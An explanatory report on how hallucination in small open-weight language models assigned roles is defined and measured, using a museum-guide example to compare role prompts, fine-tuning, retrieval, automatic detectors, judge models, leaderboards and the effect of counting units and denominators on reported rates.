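# Hallucination in small open language models given a role: how it is measured and why it rises outside the training domain

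## Small open models in assigned roles, and what counts as a hallucination

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first set these numbers in pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A small open-weight model, or small model, has up to about 15 billion parameters, which its developer lets anyone download, run and retrain.

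Developers often give such a model one role, such as shop assistant, tutor or game character, and specify which subjects it should and should not handle. Users then ask questions that its training did not prepare it for, and the model often produces a fluent answer anyway. When that answer presents something false as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer because the airline's support chatbot had invented a rule about bereavement fares. Answering questions about fares was part of the chatbot's role, so hallucinations also occur on subjects a model is meant to handle. Researchers disagree about how much more common they are on subjects outside a model's training, and about why.

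### Which models count as small, and why people run them

Sources differ on how large a "small" model can be. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, reserves the term for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) treats 1 to 7 billion as the practical range for a single machine, while *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) includes a model with 14 billion. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls a model with 30 billion small.

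Memory is a less arbitrary way to define a small model. At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model need about 14 gigabytes. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) lists the same figure. Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, reduces this to 7 gigabytes at 8 bits and, by the same arithmetic, 3.5 at 4 bits. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, a benchmark of models on phones, counts a model as small if it fits in 8 gigabytes after quantization, including the working memory for about 8,000 tokens of text. A 7-billion-parameter model on a phone or a modest laptop is therefore usually a compressed copy, and its answers can differ from those of the 16-bit original.

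Parameter count is also only a rough guide to ability. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports a programmer's trial of three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on one laptop. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest model passed 80 of 87 checks and the two larger ones passed 84 each. The checks covered routine jobs, such as pulling fields out of a sentence. Recall of obscure facts may well depend more on size. Differences in training can also confound comparisons across sizes. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) acknowledges that its results do not isolate the effect of parameter count, because some of its models had been trained for conversation and others had not.

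A model can be open-weight without being open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source AI. This hampers the study of hallucination, because outsiders cannot directly check whether a subject was rare in the training data. Some releases are partial exceptions. Cornelißen (2026), in *MiniCPM5-2B*, praised the developer OpenBMB for releasing training datasets along with its model.

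People run these models on their own machines mostly because they pay no fee per token, need no internet connection and send no text to an outside company. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) gives speed as another reason. Its tuned 3-billion-parameter models took about 45 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card to identify how two things in a text are related, though a chat reply of several sentences takes longer. The paper also warns that running a model locally does not by itself guarantee privacy, since logs, an unsecured disk or usage reporting can still expose what people type.

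Alibaba's Qwen family is probably the most common choice. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, and more than 500 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which also come in much larger sizes. Downloads are only a loose proxy for use, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. But Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, described Qwen in August 2026 as part of the "default workflow" of developers choosing what to fine-tune and deploy. Other small models in circulation in late 2026 include the smaller versions of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, Mistral's Ministral 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters), Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B and OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-2B.

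Research lags behind the models on this list. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (August 2026) tested Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Qwen3, and *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (July 2026) still included the original Mistral-7B from 2023.

### Three ways to assign a role

Suppose a small maritime museum runs a 7-billion-parameter language model as a guide on a tablet, next to a display on how sailors learned to find their longitude. The museum wants the guide to answer questions about its collection, ships and navigation, and to decline other questions.

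The easiest way to give a model a role is a role prompt (also called a system prompt), a standing instruction that the software places before whatever the visitor types. It might describe the museum, list the permitted subjects and supply a polite sentence for declining other questions. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The model processes the instruction as more text to continue from, and whatever pretraining stored about cookery or football remains available, so only experiments can show how well the instruction works. Small models can also misapply an instruction that a larger one follows. According to *Less Is More*, whose app needed short hints for a word game, a small model given the same prompt may translate the field names of a data format into another language, cut the reply off halfway, or return a correctly formatted record with the wrong values. The last error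 causes the most trouble for anyone counting false answers, because a check of the format alone misses it.

The museum could instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Staff might write a thousand visitors' questions with good answers, and training would adjust the parameters to make similar answers more probable. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Character-LLM* with nine characters, including Beethoven, Julius Caesar and Lord Voldemort. They trained a separate copy of Meta's LLaMA 7B for each character, using an average of about 1,600 scenes. A larger OpenAI model had written the scenes from biographical profiles, adding dialogue and detail that the profiles lacked. Training one character took about an hour on eight data-centre graphics processors.

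A museum is unlikely to own eight of those, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes the job cheaper. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. A 7-billion-parameter model of the LLaMA type contains many square tables of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Call one of them W; it turns an input x into Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A with r rows and 4,096 columns, so that the output becomes

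Wx + BAx,

usually with a constant that scales the second term. If r is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers for that table in place of about 16.8 million, or one for every 256. The museum can keep the added weights as a small separate file and remove them at will. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) lists LoRA among the methods that deployments of small models typically combine, alongside quantization and training examples written by larger models.

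Retrieval, the third method, supplies documents when a question is asked. Beforehand, software splits the museum's catalogue into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a visitor asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and pastes them into the prompt with an instruction to answer from them. The search may fetch the wrong passage, or the model may add claims that the right passage doesn't support, and these errors need different fixes. The pasted text also uses memory, which is limited on a tablet.

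In practice, people mix these methods. Shao and colleagues put a short description of the character and setting at the start of every training example, so their fine-tuned characters also had a role prompt. A finding about "role-playing models" means little unless the reader knows which combination of methods produced it.

### False, unsupported, or out of place

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false, or that goes beyond the source the model was instructed to use. In 2017, Google researchers used the word for machine translations that were unrelated to the source text. When Meta released its BlenderBot 2 chatbot in 2021, it defined hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true", without mentioning a source.

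A reply can contain one form of hallucination without the other. Suppose the display includes a replica of H4, the sea watch that John Harrison completed in 1759, and retrieval gives the guide a label that describes only the replica. If the guide adds that the original is in Greenwich, that is true but not supported by the label. If the label misprints the date as 1795 and the guide repeats it, the reply matches its source but is false. A grader who checks only against the label would fail the first reply and pass the second, while one who checks against an encyclopedia would do the reverse.

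An off-topic answer is a different fault. It either answers a question that the model should have declined in its role or fails to address the question, and it may still be true. The correct response to a question outside the role is abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know" or "I can only help with the museum". The table sorts four possible answers from the guide.

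| | Within the role: who built H4? | Outside the role: what is the capital of Australia? |
|---|---|---|
| True | John Harrison (a good answer) | Canberra (off-topic, no hallucination) |
| False | Thomas Mudge, another London watchmaker (a hallucination) | Sydney (off-topic and a hallucination) |

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated units divided by all the units counted, where a unit may be a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim. A published rate means very little unless the paper also states its unit and denominator. With answers as the unit, the guide's rate is two in four. A researcher who also counted every breach of the role as a hallucination would report three in four from the same answers. If the guide had declined both times it was asked about Australia, one hallucination would remain, and the rate would be one in four with abstentions counted in the denominator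 or one in two with them excluded.

Some critics dislike the word "hallucination" because it credits a machine with something like perception. Nanna Inie and the linguist Emily Bender have proposed "undesirable output" instead. The objection is reasonable, but the replacement is too broad here, since the museum wants neither "Canberra" nor "Sydney" as an answer and only one of them is false.

Shao and colleagues coined the term "character hallucination" in *Character-LLM* for cases where a role-playing model displays knowledge its character could not have. For example, a person from ancient Rome who is asked how to write Python "should be confused rather than deliberately start coding". To prevent such hallucinations, they added what they called protective scenes to the training examples, in which another figure keeps pressing the character about things foreign to its identity and the character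 responds with bewilderment. They observed that a small number of these scenes was enough for the trained characters to feign ignorance on new provocations too.

Working Python code is correct even when a Roman character writes it, so it belongs in the same cell of the table as "Canberra". The term "character hallucination" still has some justification, because if the model should treat the character's biography as its source, then that source doesn't support fluent Python, and the reply misrepresents the character. But this reading counts accurate statements as errors whenever they are out of character, so a rate based on it no longer measures falsehood. It seems better to class character hallucination as a kind of off-topic answer, and to call it a hallucination in the ordinary sense only when the content is also false or the model's instructions made the biography its source.

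An off-topic answer can still be within the character's knowledge. A modern museum guide may know the capital of Australia, even though telling visitors is not part of the job. If the museum had cast the tablet as Harrison himself, who died in 1776, "Canberra" would be a character hallucination as well as off-topic, because the city dates from 1913.

### Three meanings of "outside the training domain"

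Researchers use this phrase or similar ones for three situations, each with a different explanation of why hallucinations become more common.

The subject of a question may be rare in the pretraining data. Suppose a visitor asks the guide who commanded the town's lifeboat in 1894. The question is within the role and has the same simple form as the guide's training examples, but perhaps two pages of text in the world contain the answer, and pretraining may have included neither. In this case, the explanation for a hallucination is that the model lacks the knowledge. Most developers do not release their training data, so researchers generally have to estimate rarity from something else, such as how often a name appears in a public collection of text.

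The task may differ from the fine-tuning examples. Suppose each of the museum's thousand examples pairs a question about a single object with a confident two-sentence answer. A visitor then asks whether H4 or a good pendulum clock would have kept better time on a voyage to Jamaica. The subject is well documented and within the role, but no example showed how to compare objects or admit doubt. If the model invents an answer, it does so because fine-tuning taught it to produce two confident sentences whether or not it had grounds for them.

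The question may also lie outside the role, as the one about Australia does. The fact is common in pretraining data and the question takes an ordinary form, so neither missing knowledge nor an unfamiliar task is an obvious cause of error. The third explanation is that the role prompt does not keep the model within its role, so the guide answers questions it should have declined. Some of those answers will be false, and abstaining would have prevented them.

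These pairings show where each explanation most plainly predicts a rise, but an explanation can also apply outside its pairing. A habit of invention learned in fine-tuning, for example, would do the most damage on rare subjects, where the model has the least to draw on. A single question can also fall outside the training domain in all three senses. If a visitor asks for a limerick about the lifeboat captain's football career and the model invents a goal, a researcher can't tell from that answer which of the three was responsible.

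## Counting hallucinations with automatic checks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the museum's guide invents more outside its training domain than within it. She writes 500 questions inside the domain and 500 outside it, then collects five answers to each question from each of four versions of the guide. That gives her 20,000 answers to grade, and she has to start again whenever somebody edits the role prompt. A program can grade that many answers overnight, but every such program makes errors, and the hallucination rate it produces depends heavily on what it counts and what it divides by.

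### The case for a test that anyone can rerun

Automatic checks can grade far more responses than people can. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) graded about 150,000 responses from 14 language models, which would have been far too slow and expensive by hand. Repeatability matters at least as much. A fixed program gives the same answer the same grade every time, while human judges tire and disagree with one another. If the guide's hallucination rate rises after fine-tuning, the researcher can rule out a change in grading standards as the cause. Other researchers can also run the same test on later models.

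Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) make this case more fully in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. They want developers to have tests they can run privately as often as they like, because otherwise teams tune their models against public leaderboards. They cite a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models to the scoring data, more than all the other entrants combined, and claimed a 10.2% relative improvement on the state of the art. With that many attempts, some of the improvement may well have been luck. They also want the questions, code and scores to be public, so that outsiders can find mistakes and buyers can read a model's error rates much as patients read the side effects on a medicine label. Finally, they want experts in the subject to help build the test from the beginning.

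That last demand comes from an experiment the researchers ran themselves, which went wrong. They assembled 64 questions about election procedures and medical complaints. A political consultant helped write the election questions, but the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves and brought in a physician only to answer them. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the same questions and ran both sets of answers through software that computed 12 scores, including a total for hallucination. The physician scored considerably worse than the language model. He cited no evidence, and when the researchers pressed him on what source he would cite if he had to, he replied "med school". His answers were also dense with factual claims (14.9 on the software's scale, against 5.0 for the model), which raised his total.

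The sample was only one physician and one old model, but a single case is enough to show that those scores measured style rather than truth. A curator who tells visitors, without a footnote, that Harrison finished H4 in 1759 would score just as badly. Some people object that experts cost too much, often several hundred dollars an hour, but Norman and colleagues reply that teams can share expert questions and reuse them on every later model. The objection is weaker still for a museum or a shop, which already employs people who know its subject.

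A more serious drawback of putting test questions on the web is that developers may train on them, by accident or otherwise, and a later model can then reproduce the answers. Keeping the test private avoids this, but outsiders can't check it. Publishing the code and a sample of the questions while holding back the rest seems a reasonable compromise.

### Matching an answer, or checking it claim by claim

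The simplest detector compares the model's answer with a stored correct one. It runs almost instantly, but it needs questions with one short answer, such as who built H4. It also makes crude mistakes. A program that looks for "John Harrison" marks "Harrison, a carpenter from Yorkshire" as wrong and "Thomas Mudge, not John Harrison" as correct.

In *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025), string matching agreed with expert labels on only 69.4% of 500 answers. Three annotators had labelled the answers as accurate or hallucinated, with the correct answer in front of them. The study's matching rule treats any response without the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which would invalidate a study of a guide whose instructions tell it to decline some questions.

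Matching also fails on long answers, which usually mix true and false statements. Ravichander and colleagues instead split a model's response into small units and check each one against a source suited to the task. For a Python program, their software looks up every imported package in the official Python index. For a list of academic references, it searches for each title in the Semantic Scholar database. For a summary, GPT-3.5 splits the text into separate facts and decides whether the original article supports each one.

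When a language model verified the units, the team also checked 100 per task by hand. They agreed with the verifier on 91% of units from summaries and 92% from simplified texts. Agreement fell to 83% on a third task, in which the verifier had to decide whether a model had accepted the premise of a question about a meeting that never happened.

Claim checking needs a source that covers the subject, and such sources are hardest to find for the questions that matter most here. If the guide correctly names the man who commanded the lifeboat in 1894, a verifier that searches Wikipedia will find no support and reject the claim. The check can also pass bad citations. As Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge, a real paper passes the Semantic Scholar search even if it has nothing to do with the claim it is cited for. Their scores also don't penalize omissions, so a guide that makes one safe statement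 and stops can get a perfect score.

### Classifiers and judge models

A trained classifier is a model trained to score how well a source supports a piece of text. Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval systems, makes a well-known family of these called HHEM. HHEM scores run from 0 to 1, and Vectara treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Such classifiers need little computing power. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the publicly downloadable version runs on a consumer graphics card, and takes under 1.5 seconds per check on an Intel processor without a graphics card.

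The expensive part of training a hallucination classifier is getting thousands of labelled examples. For *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) started from Wikipedia passages, each with a question and its correct answer. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrite each answer to include an error, such as a wrong date, number or name, and mark the characters it had changed. They then trained a model with 140 million parameters to label every token as supported or unsupported by the passage. On held-out examples in Danish and German, it labelled about 90% of tokens correctly. But GPT-5-mini had written the errors in those examples too, so the classifier may do worse on the errors that small models actually make. Thoresen and Smart say that it may overestimate hallucination, particularly in languages with noisier training data, and they call for checks against human annotations.

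A classifier of this type cannot work without a source, and mistakes in the source, such as a misprinted date on the museum's label, can cause mistakes in its results. Some classifiers also miss many hallucinations. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists a Vectara detector with 100% precision and 26.9% recall. Every answer it flagged contained a hallucination, but it caught only about one in four of the answers that had one, so it would report a rate roughly a quarter of the true one. The same page gives a recall of 23.3% for "Lettuce", presumably the LettuceDetect toolkit that Thoresen and Smart used. These figures are second-hand and come from one test set, so they suggest that low recall is a risk but don't reliably measure it.

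A judge model is a general language model prompted to grade an answer. It handles paraphrase far better than string matching does. Urlana and colleagues gave three judge models the question, the correct answer and the response to grade, and each agreed with the human labels on about 90% of the 500 answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which anyone can download, agreed on 89.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 89.8%. The researchers used the Qwen model for the rest of their labelling, partly so that others could reproduce the work. If a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the test exactly.

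Judges do better when they are given a correct answer, a source or examples. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) describes a judge whose prompt includes examples of hallucinations that people have already marked in other texts. A judge given none of these can rely only on what it learned in training, so it tends to accept false statements that it would have written itself.

### Asking the same question several times

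Even without a correct answer or a source to check against, a researcher can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If she asks the guide five times who commanded the lifeboat and it names five different men, at least four of those answers are wrong.

Urlana and colleagues turned this idea into a classifier. Their software collects k answers to a question. A language model trained on pairs of sentences then scores each pair of answers for entailment (one implies the other), contradiction or neither. The contradiction score for answer i is its average over the other answers:

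C_i = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ c_ij, summed over every j other than i,

where c_ij is the contradiction score between answers i and j. The software averages the entailment and neutral scores in the same way, and also scores each answer against the question, since five answers can agree with each other and still miss the point. A classifier takes these numbers and labels each answer. If it labels at least half of them as hallucinated, the verdict on the question is "hallucinated".

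The method outperformed SelfCheckGPT, an earlier consistency checker. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 against 0.65 on clues from the quiz show Jeopardy, and 0.78 against 0.67 on a mixture of science, mathematics and general knowledge. The method does not need correct answers when in use, but training it did require them, because Qwen2.5-32B used them to produce the labels.

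The software also reports a confidence figure, which is the share of the k labels that match the overall verdict. This figure measures agreement among the labels and is weak evidence that they are right, though Urlana and colleagues emphasize that it averages above 90%. On Jeopardy answers from Llama 3 70B, confidence was 100%, but balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on hallucinated and accurate answers, was 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The method worked much better on the answers of small models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 for Llama 3 8B and 0.93 for TinyLlama 1.1B.

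Its main weakness is that it misses errors the model repeats every time. If fine-tuning has taught the guide to credit H4 to Thomas Mudge, all five answers will agree. Consistency checks are therefore likely to catch more of the guesses a model makes when it lacks a fact than of the mistakes it has learned, which makes it hard to compare the two.

### How the unit changes the rate

Even with a perfect detector, a researcher has to decide what to count. Thoresen and Smart ran their classifier on five models' answers to 1,000 questions in each of four languages, with the relevant Wikipedia passage in the prompt. They reported the share of tokens that were hallucinated and the share of answers with at least one hallucinated token. The table shows both shares for the three small models, with tokens before the slash and answers after it.

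| | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3% / 7% | 9% / 17% | 17% / 52% | 36% / 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% / 2% | 3% / 4% | 8% / 12% | 17% / 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 8% / 13% | 20% / 27% |

The size of a difference in hallucination rates can depend on whether hallucination is counted by tokens or by answers. In Danish, the smaller of the two Qwen models hallucinates about twice as much as the larger by tokens, but more than four times as much by answers. From Danish to Icelandic, Qwen3-0.6B's token rate doubles while its answer rate rises by less than a sixth, so the same answers could be used to report either a dramatic or a modest rise in a less familiar language. The unit can even change which model ranks better. In Icelandic, a 70-billion-parameter model has a lower token rate than a 32-billion-parameter one (15% against 18%) but a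 very slightly higher answer rate (19% against 18%).

Token rates are also hard to compare across languages. The software that divides text into tokens was trained mostly on languages with a lot of text online, so it tends to split Icelandic words into more pieces than English ones. Thoresen and Smart warn that this gives the classifier more tokens to flag and could inflate the Icelandic rate. The rise is still too large and too consistent to dismiss. Every correct answer appears word for word in the passage, so missing facts can't explain the errors, and either the model or the classifier handles Icelandic badly.

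Answer rates have their own weakness because they rise with answer length. Suppose 5% of the guide's claims are false, whatever the subject, and errors are independent. An answer with one claim then has a 5% chance of containing a hallucination, while an answer with ten claims has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If questions outside the training domain get longer answers, the answer rate will rise even though the guide is no less reliable per claim.

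Claim rates avoid this, but there are two ways to average them. Ravichander and colleagues calculate the share of unsupported claims in each response, then average those shares across responses. Suppose the guide gives one answer whose only claim is false and another with nine true claims. Their method gives a rate of 50%, the mean of 100% and 0%, while pooling all ten claims gives 10%. Both methods are valid, so readers need to know which one a paper used.

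### How the denominator changes the rate

Abstentions cause more confusion than anything else in this literature. If the researcher asks the guide 100 questions and it answers 25 correctly, answers 45 wrongly, and declines 30, it has hallucinated on 45% of all questions, 64% of the questions it attempted (45 of 70), and 60% of the questions it did not answer correctly (45 of 75). All three figures appear in published work as the "hallucination rate" or under a similar name.

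Now suppose the museum writes a stricter role prompt, and the guide answers 5 correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines 80.

| Denominator | First prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 45% | 15% |
| Questions attempted | 64% | 75% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 60% | 16% |

The guide has improved greatly on two of these measures and got worse on the third. Visitors hear far fewer false statements, but a visitor who does get an answer has less reason to trust it. The guide also hardly ever helps anyone, which none of the three rates shows.

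On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. Vectara, like Ravichander and colleagues, divides by what the model attempted. Artificial Analysis, in a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, divides by everything the model failed to answer correctly, including refusals. It reasons that the model should have declined to answer these questions, so the rate shows how often it gave a wrong answer instead. The rate is a sensible measure of that, but it produces some odd comparisons, because a model that answers nearly every question correctly but rarely declines the few it can't answer will have a rate close to 100%.

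One test in *HALOGEN* shows how the choice can mislead. *HALOGEN* paired famous people whose lifetimes did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and asked each model to describe their meeting, for 1,500 pairs in all. The correct response is to refuse, so any answer is a hallucination. Because the rate covers only the prompts that a model answered, all 14 models scored 100%, even though Mistral 7B described 68% of the imaginary meetings and Llama-2 7B described almost none.

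To account for this, Ravichander and colleagues report the share of prompts answered alongside every rate. They also combine the two in a "utility score". When a model should answer, its score is the share of its claims that are supported, or zero if it declines. When it should refuse, it scores one for refusing and zero otherwise. On the imaginary meetings, Llama-2 7B scores 1.0 and Mistral 7B scores 0.32. The combined score is much more informative than the rate in this case, but when the model should have answered, it treats a refusal and a wholly false answer as equally bad, although most museums would prefer the refusal.

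### Rates and rankings from one domain to another

*HALOGEN* (2025) is best known for finding that even the best models hallucinated 4% to 86% of the facts they generated, depending on the domain. That range comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, though the paper's results also include a GPT-4 rate of 3% for summaries. Every model in the study is now old, but the variation between domains is still useful for understanding measurement, and the study covered several small models. These are the percentages of units hallucinated in four of its nine tasks.

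| | Code packages | Summaries | Biographies | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 86 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5 | 4 | 45 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 6 | 52 | 79 |
| Llama-2 7B | 6 | 4 | 51 | 57 |
| RedPajama 3B | 4 | 16 | 68 | 39 |

The scores in a row can't be compared directly to show that GPT-4 was about twenty times less reliable on one subject than on another, because each column uses a different verifier and the unit counted varies between an imported package, a fact and a whole answer. The yes/no questions ask whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a chain of flights connects two cities. The correct answer is "yes" to every prime question and "no" to all the others. A model that favours the wrong word can therefore do far worse than chance, as GPT-4 did, while one that favours the right word can score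 well without knowing the answers.

This probably explains some of the more surprising changes in rank. By hallucination rate, RedPajama 3B came twelfth of the 14 models on summaries and first on the yes/no questions, where GPT-4 came eleventh. But the rankings also differ between less artificial tasks. Ravichander and colleagues found that summarising and simplifying a text ranked the models in much the same order, as expected, since both tasks supply a source. The ranking on biographies, which a model has to write from memory, only partly matched those on the other tasks. This is because, as the table shows, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were within three points of GPT-4 on summaries, but on biographies they hallucinated three to four times as much.

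The study also found that larger models within the Llama families generally did better on tasks where a model should answer, but not on tasks where it should refuse. Llama-2 13B described 27% of the imaginary meetings it was asked about, while the smaller Llama-2 model almost always refused.

Models can also change rank when the unit and the detector stay the same. With ten answers to each question, the classifier that Urlana and colleagues built flagged Gemma 7B on 36% of Jeopardy clues and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on 51%. On the science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, it flagged Gemma more often than Phi, at 72% and 66%. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 26% to 62%. A museum that chooses its model from a general leaderboard may therefore choose the wrong one, and it would learn more by testing models on a hundred questions about ships.

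### A summarisation leaderboard

Vectara runs the most cited leaderboard. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals, and tells it to summarise each one using only the information in it. HHEM then scores every summary. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that fail, excluding articles the model declined to summarise, and Vectara publishes the answer rate next to it. The articles are private, and some run to 32,000 tokens.

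In the results Vectara published for the new collection in late 2025, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite has the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Google sells it as a fast, cheap model and does not disclose its size. IBM's open-weight Granite 4 has a slightly higher rate, as do Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are both much too big for a laptop. Several of the most capable models of the time did worse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara last updated its table in May 2026. But the pattern is encouraging for people with small machines, because sticking to a supplied text evidently doesn't require the largest model.

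It is less clear how small a model can be and still hallucinate rarely. Vectara's separate chart for small models includes those with up to 32 billion parameters, about twice the limit used here. The English results from Thoresen and Smart are a better guide to models within this report's limit. When given a passage to work from, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B hallucinated in only 2% and 3% of answers, respectively, though a short answer gives a model fewer chances to err than a summary does.

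A different detector, used on different texts, gives much higher rates. The leaderboard in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, from a project involving Vectara, covers question answering as well as summaries. The lowest rate among the selected models is 6.3%, for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The rate is 17.0% for Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, and 20.7% for Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, so here too the smaller of the two open models did better.

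Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard because it sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations. The post announcing the new results ends by recommending both. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want independent checks, which outsiders can't fully carry out. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, the leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, which is available only through the company's paid service. Anyone can download HHEM-2.1-Open, but it is older and, by Vectara's account, weaker.

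The change of detector also makes it harder to compare rates over time. Vectara reports much higher rates on the new articles than on the old ones and attributes this to longer and harder texts. But Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025), the last table for the old articles, used a different detector, HHEM-2.1. Part of the increase could come from the new detector being stricter, and measuring that part would require running both detectors on the same summaries.

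### When the detector is also a small model

People who run a small model to keep their text private can't use GPT-4o as a judge. They might instead use a second small model to check the first. In *Better Together*, Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The Lucifer dataset contains 1,000 sentences, each of which joins a true claim to a false one with the word "while". The claims come from FEVER, a collection that people had already checked against Wikipedia. One sentence pairs a false claim about how many people visit the Taj Mahal with a true one about who produced the film *Reds*. A further 100 harder sentences were written by hand. In these, the two claims are intertwined, and either, both or neither may be false. With three of the four prompts used, a model had to mark the false parts of a sentence. With the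 fourth, it had to correct them instead, and any claim it changed counted as flagged.

Exactly half the claims in the automatic set are false, so guessing would get 50% of them right. The best result was 75%, from Mistral's Ministral 8B after a vote across three of the prompts. Results depended heavily on the prompt. With one of the marking prompts, Ministral caught 99% of the false claims, but its precision was only 53%, which means it also flagged nearly nine in ten of the true claims. With the correction prompt, it caught only 56% of the false claims, but 81% of the claims it flagged were false.

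Getting both claims in a sentence right is harder. With the correction prompt, a vote among all five models got both right in 56% of sentences, only three points better than Ministral alone. On the handwritten sentences, the best model, Mistral 7B, got both right 48% of the time. When both claims were true, Mistral 7B left them alone only 28% of the time. One of the DeepSeek models left 84% of those sentences alone, but mostly because it seldom changed anything, and it handled only 8% of sentences correctly when one claim was false.

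These figures are somewhat rough. Scoring on the automatic set required exact matches, so a model lost a point for rephrasing a true claim. On the handwritten set, three annotators independently judged half of the outputs, and their agreement about Mistral 7B, which appeared to perform best, was only fair. A false claim also counted as handled correctly if the model replaced it with a different falsehood, which makes the results look better than they are. Kletz and colleagues themselves advise caution about the models' corrections.

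Still, a model that is right about three claims in four is poorly suited to measuring a hallucination rate of 5% or 10%. The test was also hard, because the models had to judge claims about films and footballers from memory. Small models do much better when they are given evidence to check against. *Better Together* included *Osiris* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter detector trained to compare an answer with source documents. Its developers reported that it caught more hallucinations than GPT-4o, with competitive precision, on a test that supplied the sources. On Lucifer, which supplied none, its best accuracy on single claims was 67%. *HalluGuard* (2025) similarly reports that a small reasoning model trained to check claims against evidence can compete with larger open and closed models.

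A museum that can run only small models should ask whether the catalogue supports the guide's answer, rather than ask one of those models whether the answer is true. It should use a detector trained for that question, such as HHEM-2.1-Open, which runs on an ordinary computer. Using a copy of the guide's own model as the judge would be misleading on rare subjects, because the copy would lack the same facts. For questions the catalogue doesn't cover, such as the name of the lifeboat's commander, the museum can compare repeated answers, but someone will eventually have to check the archive. Whatever detector the museum picks, a curator should grade about a hundred of the same answers by hand, because the detectors above range from one that misses three-quarters of hallucinations to one that flags almost everything.

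## Counting hallucinations by asking volunteers

The museum's curator can grade perhaps a hundred answers in an afternoon. Some of the museum's thousands of visitors would each judge a few dozen more as volunteers, without pay or expert knowledge of the subject. Volunteers can reliably spot an answer that ignores the question, but they are much worse at spotting a confident answer that is false, so a hallucination rate based only on their verdicts can be badly wrong.

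### What volunteers can judge

The main argument for volunteers is that they resemble the guide's users. They have about as much knowledge and patience as a visitor, so they may notice confusing or evasive wording that a curator would overlook. Their mistakes are also useful because they show which falsehoods visitors would probably miss, and these do more harm than obvious ones. For example, if most volunteers accept a false date, most visitors probably will too.

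Volunteers can also tell whether an answer fits the question. Someone who knows nothing about marine clocks can see that an answer about the gift shop doesn't fit a question about H4. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with paid crowdworkers by including answers that a model had written for a different request. The workers rated the mismatched answer below the one next to it more than 97% of the time. They also agreed closely about whether a model had refused a request, which matters for a guide that is supposed to decline some questions.

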